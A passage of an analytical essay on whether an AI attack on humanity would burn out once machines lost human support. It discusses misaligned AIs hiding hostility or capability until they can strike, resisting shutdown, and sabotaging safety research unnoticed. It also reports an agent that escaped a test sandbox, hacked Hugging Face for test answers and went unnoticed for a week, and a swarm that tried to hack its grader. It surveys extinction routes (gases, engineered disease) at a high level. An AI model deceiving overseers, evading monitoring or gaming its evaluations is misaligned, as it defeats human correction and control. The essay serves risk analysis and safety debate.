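The model uses a single rate, rC, for both electricity, which might fail within a day, and chips, which could last for years. D also doesn't depend on C, so in the equations the attack continues at full strength even after the computers have stopped. The model can show whether an AI would survive its own attack, but not whether the harm would then stop, which is the question in premise 5.

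### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

Dependence on people gives a far-sighted AI a strong reason to wait. Yudkowsky expects such an AI to hide any hostility and look safe while it raises its chance of success from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%. It would strike only when waiting longer would be worse for it than the tiny remaining risk of failure.

Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of safety while an AI still needs people. Suppose a new AI has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being misaligned but patient. A safe AI has a 99% chance of getting through a year without a serious incident, and a patient misaligned one has a 95% chance. After a year without a serious incident, the chance that the AI is misaligned falls only from 10% to 9.6%. If a misaligned AI were impatient and had only a 20% chance of getting through the year without a serious incident, that chance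 would fall to about 2%.

It may also be hard to tell when an AI has stopped needing people. In Mohseni's model, people would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it as one. If such an AI loses little enough by hiding its ability, and highly capable AIs are not too common, they all hide it, including the aligned ones, because they too value continuing to run. Concealment would therefore not be evidence of misalignment, and tests would reveal little about capability. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, and not basing the decision to halt an AI on its capability alone.

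Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developers may retrain or replace it. Suppose a misaligned AI gains nothing unless it takes over, and an attack has a 5% chance of success now but a 90% chance in ten years. If its developers have a 20% chance of replacing it each year, it has an 11% chance of lasting ten years, so waiting gives it about a 10% chance of success and is the better choice. If the chance of replacement is 30% a year, waiting gives it only about a 2.5% chance, and attacking now is better. AI companies replace their models quickly (Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 in nine months), so an AI that cared only about its own version's success might not wait long.

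Saklakov (2026) studied this pressure in a formal model in which people may shut an AI down, and found that a misaligned AI with almost any goal would try to avoid shutdown. But an AI with poor prospects has alternatives to a desperate attack. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical misaligned AI in 2028, called CoCo-Q, that knows it is too weak to take over. It does what its developers ask most of the time and sabotages some safety research when it can do so unnoticed. It never attempts a takeover, but its more capable successor attempts one and succeeds.

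This can serve the early AI's goals even if the AI doesn't survive, as long as its successor shares them. If it expects the successor to have different goals, it might do better to make a deal with people. Redwood Research suggests developers could give money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests, in return for the AI admitting it is misaligned and helping to make later models safe.

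Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect deals, applying a standard theory of war to humans and AI. Suppose two equally strong sides are fighting over some resources and a war would destroy a fifth of them. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original total from fighting, so both would do better with an even split. Dependence on people makes war even less attractive for the AI. If victory left it with only a tenth of the resources in a form it could use, it could expect just 5% from fighting, and almost any peaceful settlement would be better.

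Deals fail when one side can't trust the other to keep its word. Goldstein points out that a rapidly improving AI can't easily convince people that it will honour today's terms once it is much stronger. People may then want to act while they still can, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the AI may strike first because it expects this. Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion and recommends finding ways to bind AI to future terms while people can still halt its development.

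These pressures would all make an early attack more likely. But the argument from fragility is strongest early on, when the AI would still depend heavily on human labour. That dependence could cut an attack short even if it didn't prevent one.

### Attackers that don't care whether they survive

The last objection Heninger considered was that an AI might not mind destroying itself. He replied that the usual reason to expect an AI to kill everyone is that it has long-term goals, and that it has to survive to make sure those goals are met. An AI without long-term goals would have less reason to protect itself, but also less reason to seize the world's resources. He acknowledged that an AI might commit murder-suicide, as some people do, but he found this less worrying than an AI that kills to gain power.

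His reply covers AIs that plan to take over, but an AI could kill on a large scale without planning to rule afterwards. In April 2023 an anonymous user gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but it was far too weak to do any damage. A much more capable agent with the same instructions might never check whether anyone would be left to run the power stations. If it did check, it might carry on anyway, because its orders didn't require it to survive. Deterrence wouldn't work on such an AI, so somebody would have to deter the person giving the orders, who might also be willing to die.

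An AI without long-term goals could cause a disaster while trying to finish a task by the end of the day. The prospect of its own power supply collapsing the following week would not affect its decision. A careless AI with long-term goals could do the same by failing to work out the consequences.

An AI that plans carefully and wants to survive could also make mistakes. Deterrence depends on the AI's beliefs about its supply chain, and those beliefs may be wrong. For example, it might count its robots and chip factories, conclude that it no longer needed people, and discover after attacking that an essential process had relied on a technician in Taiwan. Goldstein lists the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba among the wars that began because one side badly overestimated its chances, and notes that a war between humans and AI would have no precedents to learn from.

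Other AIs might step in to stop the attacker. *The AI Apocalypse Myth* predicts that a suicidal AI would face a "pitched battle" against all the AIs that would prefer to go on existing, much as police officers deal with dangerous people. This could be a safeguard against a single reckless system if the others noticed in time and were strong enough to stop it. A reader replied that this safeguard would work only while the death of humanity would also destroy the other AIs. Once they could all manage without people, they would have much less reason to intervene.

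Vermeer's conclusions are more reassuring about careless attackers, since he says that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult to carry out. An AI that attacked without securing its power supply might kill billions of people, but it would probably stop running before it could find the last isolated communities. It could still cause extinction if it had already started something that would keep killing people after the AI stopped.

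## Whether harm stops when the machine stops

Premise 5 is that the harm stops when the system stops. Some harms do, but many last for years or centuries afterwards, and a few grow by themselves.

One formula covers all these cases. Let H₀ be the amount of something harmful, such as tonnes of a pollutant or numbers of a pest, at the moment the device stops. After t years the amount is

H(t) = H₀ × e^(−kt)

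where k is the rate at which it disappears. If k is very large, the harm is over almost at once. If k is small, the harm fades slowly, halving every 0.69/k years. If k is negative, the harm grows. Premise 5 needs a large k, but k depends on what the device has released, and a device that breaks within a day can release something that lasts for centuries.

### Harms that end, last or grow

In 2012 a driver in New Jersey used a small GPS jammer, apparently to stop his employer from tracking his truck. It interfered with a satellite-based landing system that Newark airport was testing, but the interference ended when the jammer stopped. Likewise, an AI that attacked people with armed drones would kill no one else once its computers and drones stopped. A computer worm also fits premise 5, even though it multiplies, because it needs working machines and would stop when those machines lost power.

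Reactor 4 at Chernobyl destroyed itself within seconds during a test on 26 April 1986, and the fire in its core burned for about ten days. The accident released caesium-137, among other materials. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about thirty years, so its decay rate k is about 0.023 a year. Forty years after the accident, about 40% of it remains (0.5 to the power 40/30). Caesium-137 gives off radiation only as it decays, so about 40% of its radiation is still to come.

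In RBC-Ukraine's *Chornobyl catastrophe 40 years later*, Serhiy Kireev, who heads the centre that monitors radiation around the plant, says the caesium and strontium will take about 300 years to clear. That is ten half-lives of caesium, which would leave a thousandth of the original amount. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so nearly all of it will still be there after 300 years.

The Soviet authorities moved about 115,000 people away from Chernobyl within three weeks of the accident and another 220,000 in later years, according to Power Magazine. An area of 2,600 square kilometres is still uninhabited, and Fortune (2026) reports that more than 2,200 people still work at the defunct plant. Engineers built a steel arch over the ruined reactor to contain the radioactive material for 100 years, but a Russian drone has damaged it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency warns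 that it may not last that long. Without the workers, nobody would repair the arch or fight the forest fires that spread contamination. Losing human labour would therefore make this harm worse, contrary to the argument from fragility.

Lasting harm can also be mild. The level of radiation that keeps the zone closed corresponds to a cancer risk of roughly one in 10,000 a year, according to the University of Portsmouth's *The inconvenient truth about Chernobyl*. The people who cleaned up after the accident lost two to three months of life expectancy on average, compared with about ten years for a smoker. Chernobyl is a clear counterexample to premise 5, but it does not threaten humanity as a whole.

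Ozone-depleting gases have spread much further. Most came from refrigerators, spray cans and foams, many of which people threw away decades ago. The gases take decades to break down, and the chlorine they release can destroy ozone repeatedly without being used up. In 1987, countries agreed to phase out the gases. The amount over the Antarctic peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's article *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. A 2022 international assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

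Those dates may be too early. New research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used to make other products could delay recovery by up to ten years. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the US atmospheric agency NOAA.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend, because it also depends on the weather high over the Antarctic. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles (27 million square kilometres), according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

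The harm living things do can grow as they reproduce. In December 1859 the clipper *Lightning* reached Melbourne with 24 rabbits for a landowner. The ship burned and sank ten years later, but the rabbits kept multiplying. By the 1920s Australia had about 10 billion, on a commonly quoted estimate, so their number had doubled roughly every two years. In 1950 the government released a disease that at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. The survivors' descendants were more resistant, so rabbits are still a pest in Australia.

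European ships also brought diseases to the Americas. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that the resulting epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population. Stopping the ships after the first landings would not have stopped the epidemics. Even so, indigenous peoples survived on both continents.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that the team then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and a disaster that left survivors did not count. They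 examined nuclear war, disease and climate change.

They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Burning cities would put smoke into the upper atmosphere, but less than the ash from the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The smoke could still block sunlight for years, so this nuclear winter is another harm that would outlast the machines. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, which would leave about 3 billion alive, although another research team expects much less smoke.

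Disease was harder to dismiss. RAND thought a combination of engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, and that an AI might be able to spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves. The team could not say whether disease was likely to cause extinction, but they could not rule it out.

RAND thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move to cooler places, even the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough for people. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis.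 But they were unsure what AI would contribute.

RAND mostly studied each danger by itself. It acknowledged that an attacker could combine them, and then no single one would have to be as deadly. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks combinations are more plausible than any single cause, but still calls total extinction "a very high bar".

### Survivors and isolated communities

A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000 survivors. RAND thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To reduce the population to 5,000, a disaster would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity.

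The survivors would also have to find one another. If they were scattered at random, a village of 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of having no survivors. Greater Tokyo, with more than 30 million people, would have over 3,000 survivors. They would have a huge amount of tinned food each, but no electricity or running water, and few would know how to farm.

A community that the disease never reached would be much better off, because its families, skills and food supply would be intact. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa closed the territory to shipping, and it recorded no influenza deaths. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where a ship from New Zealand landed infected passengers, about a fifth of the population died.

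Having many such communities protects humanity as spare machines protect a computer system. Suppose there are 200 isolated communities, each large enough to survive alone, and a disease has a 95% chance of reaching and destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the chance that it destroys all 200 is 0.95^200, or about one in 28,500. If each chance is 99.9% instead, the chance of losing them all is about 82%. An attacker would therefore have to be extraordinarily thorough, because humanity could survive the deaths of billions of people if a few of these communities remained.

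RAND required the AI to be able to carry on without human support because, by the time it was hunting for the last communities, the workers who ran the power stations would be dead or in hiding. In RAND's disease scenario, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

The RAND team was looking for ways an AI could cause extinction, and found that the AI would need to keep running while its support was collapsing. This is the best evidence for the argument from fragility, partly because the team was not trying to defend it. The earlier estimates for unattended power stations suggest that an AI that relied on the public grid might have only days to kill everyone. A few drones with solar panels could last much longer, but they would have to find every community and have some way of destroying it.

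### Harm that needs no follow-up

RAND's requirement fails if the harm can reach the last survivors without help. A lasting harm could do this by making everywhere uninhabitable for longer than people can shelter from it. Suppose the harm starts at 100 times the level that people can survive. It has to halve 6.6 times before they can come out:

waiting time = half-life × log₂(100)

If people had to wait for a harm to fall to 1% of its initial strength, they would wait a little under seven years for a harm with a half-life of one year, and about two centuries for one with a half-life of thirty years. A community with supplies for ten years would survive the first harm but not the second, even if both began at the same strength and the AI stopped on the first day.

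The heat-trapping gases would meet this condition, if RAND's calculation is right. They would be a common cause of failure for all 200 communities in the example above, because they would mix through the whole atmosphere and reach every island. Once the AI had released enough gas, it would not need to search for anyone. Vermeer wrote that an AI lacking any of RAND's four requirements would fail. But The Sociable's account of the gas scenario lists only three minimum capabilities: the goal of extinction, control of large-scale chemical manufacturing and the ability to hide what is happening. The ability to carry on without people isn't among them and seems unnecessary in this scenario.

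The AI would still need its factories until it had made enough gas. Making a few hundred million tonnes would take a lot of industry, since that is close to the weight of all the plastic the world makes in a year. With today's technology, it would also take many workers. Those workers need a habitable planet, but that would protect humanity only if the heat stopped production before the amount of gas became lethal. The Earth takes years to warm fully after the gases enter the air, so production could finish first.

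In principle, a growing harm could also need no follow-up, but in practice a disease that spreads between people tends to limit itself, because it needs living people to carry it and loses them as they die or stay away from one another. This matches the argument, except that the disease runs out of people rather than electricity. This limit offers less protection against an organism that can also live in animals, plants or soil. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. They feared that such bacteria could spread widely and infect people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one, and the danger is uncertain, but even an isolated village might not be safe from it.

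ÓhÉigeartaigh reports very different views of the overall danger from engineered organisms. One pair of researchers called the chance that such organisms would be the main cause of human extinction "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord put it at one in 30 over the next century. No comparable extinction has occurred, so neither estimate can be checked against one.

RAND also raised the possibility that survivors might die in some later disaster because there were so few of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year, or about 0.1% over 1,000 years. Nearly all those ancestors lived in small groups without industry, so low numbers alone don't seem to make extinction likely. But they knew how to live off the land, and the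 land was healthy. Survivors who had grown up in cities and now lived on a poisoned or overheated planet would have neither advantage, so we could infer little about their prospects from this estimate.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory objected to RAND's starting point, because people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argued that an AI could likewise take control with relatively little killing, and would then have billions of years to cause extinction by whatever means it chose.

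A commenter answered that losing control would not make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The commenter also objected that the Observatory's reply had changed the question to whether an AI could rule, when RAND had deliberately asked a narrow question about which methods could cause extinction.

The commenter is right about the change, but the time available does affect RAND's answer. Isolated communities are hard to destroy mainly because the AI's power supply may fail before it finds them. An AI that ruled a large working population would have electricity, spare parts and human searchers for as long as it stayed in charge. This scenario avoids premise 5 without refuting it, because the system never stops.

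Staying in charge is the difficult part, and the Dutch example is less helpful there. The occupation lasted five years, and it relied on German soldiers and police as well as Dutch officials who kept the country running. An AI that needed similar help could lose it. To have unlimited time, the AI would have to hold on to power until it could replace those helpers, and the surrender of a country doesn't show that it could. (People might also remain alive under its rule permanently, which is a separate danger.)

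The Observatory also complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known threats. Another method might well exist, but the same commenter thought the critics should at least give an example, since even a very clever AI would have a limited set of tools. Without an example, nobody can tell whether the unknown method would cause lasting harm or depend on machines continuing to work.

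### The conditions people need

Machines can already work in places that would kill an unprotected person. Critch and Krueger (2020) used this difference in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* to argue that humans are more fragile than machines. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and an environment free of many poisons in air and drink. They also need radiation, air pressure and temperature to stay within certain limits. Machines can be designed for the ocean floor, space and Mars, which people can visit only with machines to keep them alive.

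The argument is about prepotent AI, Critch and Krueger's term for AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way that no group of people could stop or reverse, even if everyone agreed to try. Such an AI need not be cleverer than people at everything. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

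Such large changes could make the planet uninhabitable in many ways. Each way may be unlikely, but together they add up. Suppose there are seven conditions that people need, and the AI's activity has a 10% chance of destroying each one. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one condition fails is

1 − 0.9^7 = 0.52

or 52%. The 10% is only an illustration, but the calculation explains why Critch and Krueger expected an arbitrary prepotent AI to make the Earth unsurvivable, just as an arbitrary planet would be. They recognised that real AI would not be arbitrary, since its developers could try to keep the Earth habitable. They left open how much care that would take.

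Under their definition, people must be unable to stop the change to the Earth, but the AI itself doesn't have to last. A system that released enough long-lived gas and then broke down could still qualify, because the breakdown would come too late to stop the change.

However, the fair comparison is between what a human society needs and what a machine industry needs. Critch and Krueger compared human bodies with individual machines, which leaves out how the machines are made. A rover can work on Mars for years, but people built it on Earth, in clean rooms, using parts from a large industrial economy. The factories that make AI chips need extremely pure water, filtered air and a steady temperature. A hotter, dustier or more corrosive Earth might suit a finished robot but ruin the factory that makes its chips. An AI with its own industry could seal and cool its factories, but people can also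 live in sealed buildings, submarines and space stations while somebody maintains them.

They also left out how long the harm would take. Many of the changes they had in mind would kill everyone only after building up. If an AI has to keep causing them, it needs enough power, repairs and replacement parts to last until then. A system that failed after a year would have to release a deadly amount within that year, or leave behind something that kept growing without it.

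## Whether damage could outrun breakdown and human response

Premise 6, that the system stops before humanity is beyond recovery, depends on three times:

- **Damage time** is how long the harm takes to become irreversible.
- **Machine time** is how long the system runs before it breaks down by itself.
- **Response time** is how long people take to notice the harm, find its cause and stop it.

Humanity can recover only if damage time is longer than at least one of the other two:

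damage time > min(machine time, response time)

Damage time ends when the outcome becomes unavoidable, which may be long before anyone feels the effects. If factories released a lethal amount of a heat-trapping gas in three months and the planet took ten years to warm, damage time would be three months.

The argument from fragility holds only if the machines would break down before they could do enough damage to threaten humanity as a whole. People might stop the machines sooner, but that rescue would not depend on the machines being fragile. A large attack could cut the time the machines keep running from years to days by killing power station staff, but it would probably also slow the human response.

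### Three fast accidents

Some automated systems have already failed faster than people could follow.

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began slowly. Power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and switched off, and the alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had stopped working without its operators realising. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, investigators concluded that the trouble stayed manageable for about three and a half hours. FirstEnergy might have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron. At 4:06 pm the failures began spreading uncontrollably, and seven minutes later they had crossed much of the north-eastern United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003) put the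 affected demand at 61,800 megawatts across eight states and Ontario.

Operators had no realistic chance of stopping the spread in those seven minutes. Relays, automatic switches that disconnect a line or generator before it burns out, spread the blackout because each line they disconnected pushed its load onto other lines. But they also separated the failing area from the rest of the grid and saved most of the equipment from damage, so people could restart it.

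In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an investment fund's program began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to an index of American shares. US regulators found that the program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of the price. Other programs were rapidly buying and reselling the same contracts, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. The futures lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The exchange's computers then paused trading in them for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to recover. Some shares kept trading at absurd prices, as low as one cent or as high as $100,000, for about another 15 minutes.

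On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The computers crashed, and many could not restart. Engineers withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this helped only the computers that had not yet received it. Staff had to repair many of the others by hand, one at a time.

| Accident | Duration of the rapid spread | Reach | What stopped the spread | Recovery |
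|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | 7 minutes | 50 million people | Automatic relays and the layout of the grid | Up to 4 days in parts of the United States, and over a week of rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario |
| 2010 flash crash | About 20 minutes | Nearly $1 trillion of share value | An automatic pause for the futures, and returning buyers for the shares | Most prices within half an hour; officials cancelled the absurd trades later |
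| 2024 CrowdStrike update | 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers | Engineers | About 99% of computers within 10 days |

Automatic protection did most to contain the accidents of 2003 and 2010, and people did most in 2024. The protection worked because engineers had foreseen that kind of failure and set limits beforehand. Breakdown did not contain any of these accidents. In the blackout, the breakdown was the harm, and in 2024 it slowed the recovery because crashed computers could not download the fix.

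None of the accidents came close to causing irreversible global damage, so almost any response would have been fast enough for humanity to recover. The failing systems also did nothing to avoid being stopped, whereas a misaligned AI might try to.

### An AI agent at large for a week

CrowdStrike's engineers could react quickly partly because millions of crashed computers are hard to miss. Quieter harm can take much longer to notice. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws, and had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that an agent got out of a test environment that was meant to be isolated. It then broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to the test. In *OpenAI's rogue agent went on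 a hacking spree that lasted days*, Moon (2026) cited a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed.

The disclosed damage was small. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that it had found no evidence of changes to its public models. Experts disagreed about whether the agent had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, thought it had simply cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended.

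The delay matters more to premise 6 than the word does. OpenAI later said it had added monitoring that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than each step separately. Stephen Casper of Harvard concluded that OpenAI had not had such monitoring before. The new monitoring should shorten response time, but in July the agent had a week, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that failing hardware would have stopped it sooner.

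People may also notice the harm without knowing what is causing it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. The organisers waited about a week of game time before revealing that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They chose that delay, so it doesn't measure how long discovering the cause would take. But the exercise did show that the players needed to attribute the attack properly to shape an international response.

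### Many copies of one design

AI could shorten damage time by dividing the work among many copies. If one copy would need a time T for a job, a share s of the job has to happen in sequence, and n copies split the rest perfectly, then

time needed = T × (s + (1 − s)/n)

A job of 100,000 hours would take one copy more than eleven years. If none of the work had to happen in sequence, 10,000 copies could finish it in ten hours. If 1% of the work did, they would need about 1,010 hours, or six weeks. Searching software for flaws can be split among many copies, but waiting for a ship to arrive or a factory to finish a chip can't. Extra copies therefore speed up digital damage much more than physical damage.

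Delay also does more harm when the copies spread by themselves. A week's delay multiplies their number by about five if it doubles every three days, and by about 16,000 if it doubles every twelve hours and there are enough suitable computers. When something happens as fast as the flash crash, people can rely only on protection they have already installed.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models. If 1,000 institutions each use an AI that has a 1% chance of failing dangerously this year, and the failures are independent, about ten institutions will have a failure and the rest can help. If all the failures would come from one hidden flaw, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no AI fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together, leaving no institution able to help.

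A shared design can be a weakness for an attacker too. Suppose defenders have a countermeasure with a 20% chance of working against any particular design. If the attack used ten independent designs, the chance of stopping all of them would be about one in 10 million (0.2 to the tenth power). If it used millions of copies of a single design, the chance could still be close to 20%. Some copies might survive the countermeasure, because each has its own instructions and history and they would not all react alike. If the copies all run on their developer's servers, the developer may be able to switch them off together without finding a flaw.

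Similar reasoning applies to using AI for defence. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects humanity to have many tools against a hostile AI, including comparably powerful AIs on humanity's side. These AIs would help most if their design differed from the attacker's, because defenders built from the same model might share the flaw that made the attacker dangerous.

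### Amodei's warning about a swarm

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) treats the OpenAI incident as a warning about agents acting together. The essay, published in September, describes a swarm whose members attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but acknowledges that similar, less severe incidents have happened there.

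The damage in this warning is very large but not existential. The 2003 blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, so $300 billion would equal the cost of at least 30 such blackouts, but less than 1% of the world's annual economic output. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

The fragility of machines would make little difference to a botnet of this kind, because it would run on computers that people power and repair for their own reasons. They would keep doing so as long as the botnet did not kill them or wreck the grid. Machine time could then be very long, and containment would depend on response time. The word "persistent" implies that response time could also be long, since the botnet might retake some of the computers that people had cleaned.

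Amodei proposes slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI can do and what people can control the capability-control gap. They caution that there is no common scale for measuring the two. The gap may already be dangerous even if it isn't widening, or may widen and still leave an adequate margin of safety. We therefore can't tell from rapid progress alone whether people could still respond in time. The week that OpenAI reportedly took to notice its agent is more direct evidence, but it is a single case.

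### Slow adoption and resilience

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives reasons to expect much more time. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, customers decide whether to use them, and industries slowly reorganise. Each stage has its own speed limits. If this is right, AI will not suddenly be running the power stations and armies through which it could do irreversible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as their median expectation and don't attach probabilities to it.

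The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims about slow adoption and speed limits. It also rejects the idea that people can rely on controlling AI without making sure its goals are right. The OpenAI incident supports part of this reply. One of the models involved was unreleased, so no customer had adopted it, yet the agent reached another company's systems from inside a test. Slow adoption limits the access people give to AI, but an AI could still gain more by breaking in.

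In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects on jobs because adoption is slow, but their answer to misuse is resilience, which means spreading defences across society. They consider nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If governments don't invest in resilience, they may later have to take more burdensome and less effective measures. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan concluded that the world has work to do on catastrophic risks but is on track.

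Resilience can lengthen damage time as well as shorten response time. A town with stored food and hand pumps for water can survive a long attack on the grid, whether or not the attacker's machines are fragile. These defences help much less against a harm that reaches every town, such as a long-lived gas in the atmosphere.

### Chances to intervene

A different reason for confidence is the checkpoints argument, that people could stop a dangerous AI at any of several points. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, the conclusion is only that people can prevent disaster. To do so, they have to recognise a checkpoint before passing it.

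Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could count on this even before a superintelligence existed. Models have developed abilities that their developers did not predict, and the tools for studying their inner workings can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Companies under competitive pressure also have an incentive to play down the danger. Later, a superintelligence might be so embedded in power grids and financial networks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

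The checkpoints for stopping a dangerous AI may fail together. If people had an even chance of stopping it at each of five independent checkpoints, it would get past all of them only about 3% of the time. But if there were a 20% chance that nobody would recognise the danger at any point, it would get through at least 20% of the time, however many checkpoints there were.

People would have few good options once such an AI had spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three drastic ones for RAND: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none was reliable and all risked catastrophic side effects.

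### Three hundred disasters without an extinction

Humanity has survived every technological disaster so far, which might seem to be strong evidence that it will survive the next one. Say that the record contains 300 disasters and that each had the same chance p of killing everyone, independently of the others. The chance of surviving all of them is (1 − p)^300. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on p by asking which value would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

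(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

Surviving 300 disasters cannot rule out a risk of extinction of about 1% in each one. At that rate, another 300 disasters would have a 95% chance of including at least one that causes extinction.

The true risk from most accidents is surely far below this bound, since nobody can explain how a blackout in Ohio or a bad software update would kill everyone on Earth. But that confidence comes from understanding how the accidents work, and the count adds little to it. The count helps predict the next disaster only if that disaster resembles earlier ones, and an AI that could anticipate how people would respond would be very different from a power line touching a tree.

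Another problem is that only survivors can keep such a record. If 1,000 planets each went through 300 disasters, and every disaster carried a 1% risk of extinction, about 49 planets would still have inhabitants at the end. If the risk were 0.1%, about 741 would. Historians on every surviving planet would find a perfect record of survival, whichever risk they had faced.

Some philosophers think the historians' survival is no evidence about the risk, because they could not have observed anything else. Others point out that survivors are about 15 times as common on the safer planets, so surviving is some evidence of living on one. Even on the second view, the record supports no claim stronger than the 1% bound. Disasters that killed many people but not everyone are a better source of evidence, because many people survived to study what stopped the disasters.

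### Whether safety work could make the first failure worse

People usually respond to an accident by making the technology safer, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that this could backfire with AI. They imagine a rock climber, certain to fall, who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher, so she might fall to her death instead of breaking a few bones. Safety work on AI could similarly prevent early failures and postpone the first serious one until AI is far more powerful. They define a serious failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

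Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will have a serious safety failure at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be when it first fails.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make the outcome worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that we should not make AI safer. They offer it as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is highly implausible. They don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

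The puzzle matters for fragile machines because an early failure would probably happen while AI still needed human labour. If the first serious failure came some years later, robots might be doing all the work, and the system would then no longer break down for lack of people.

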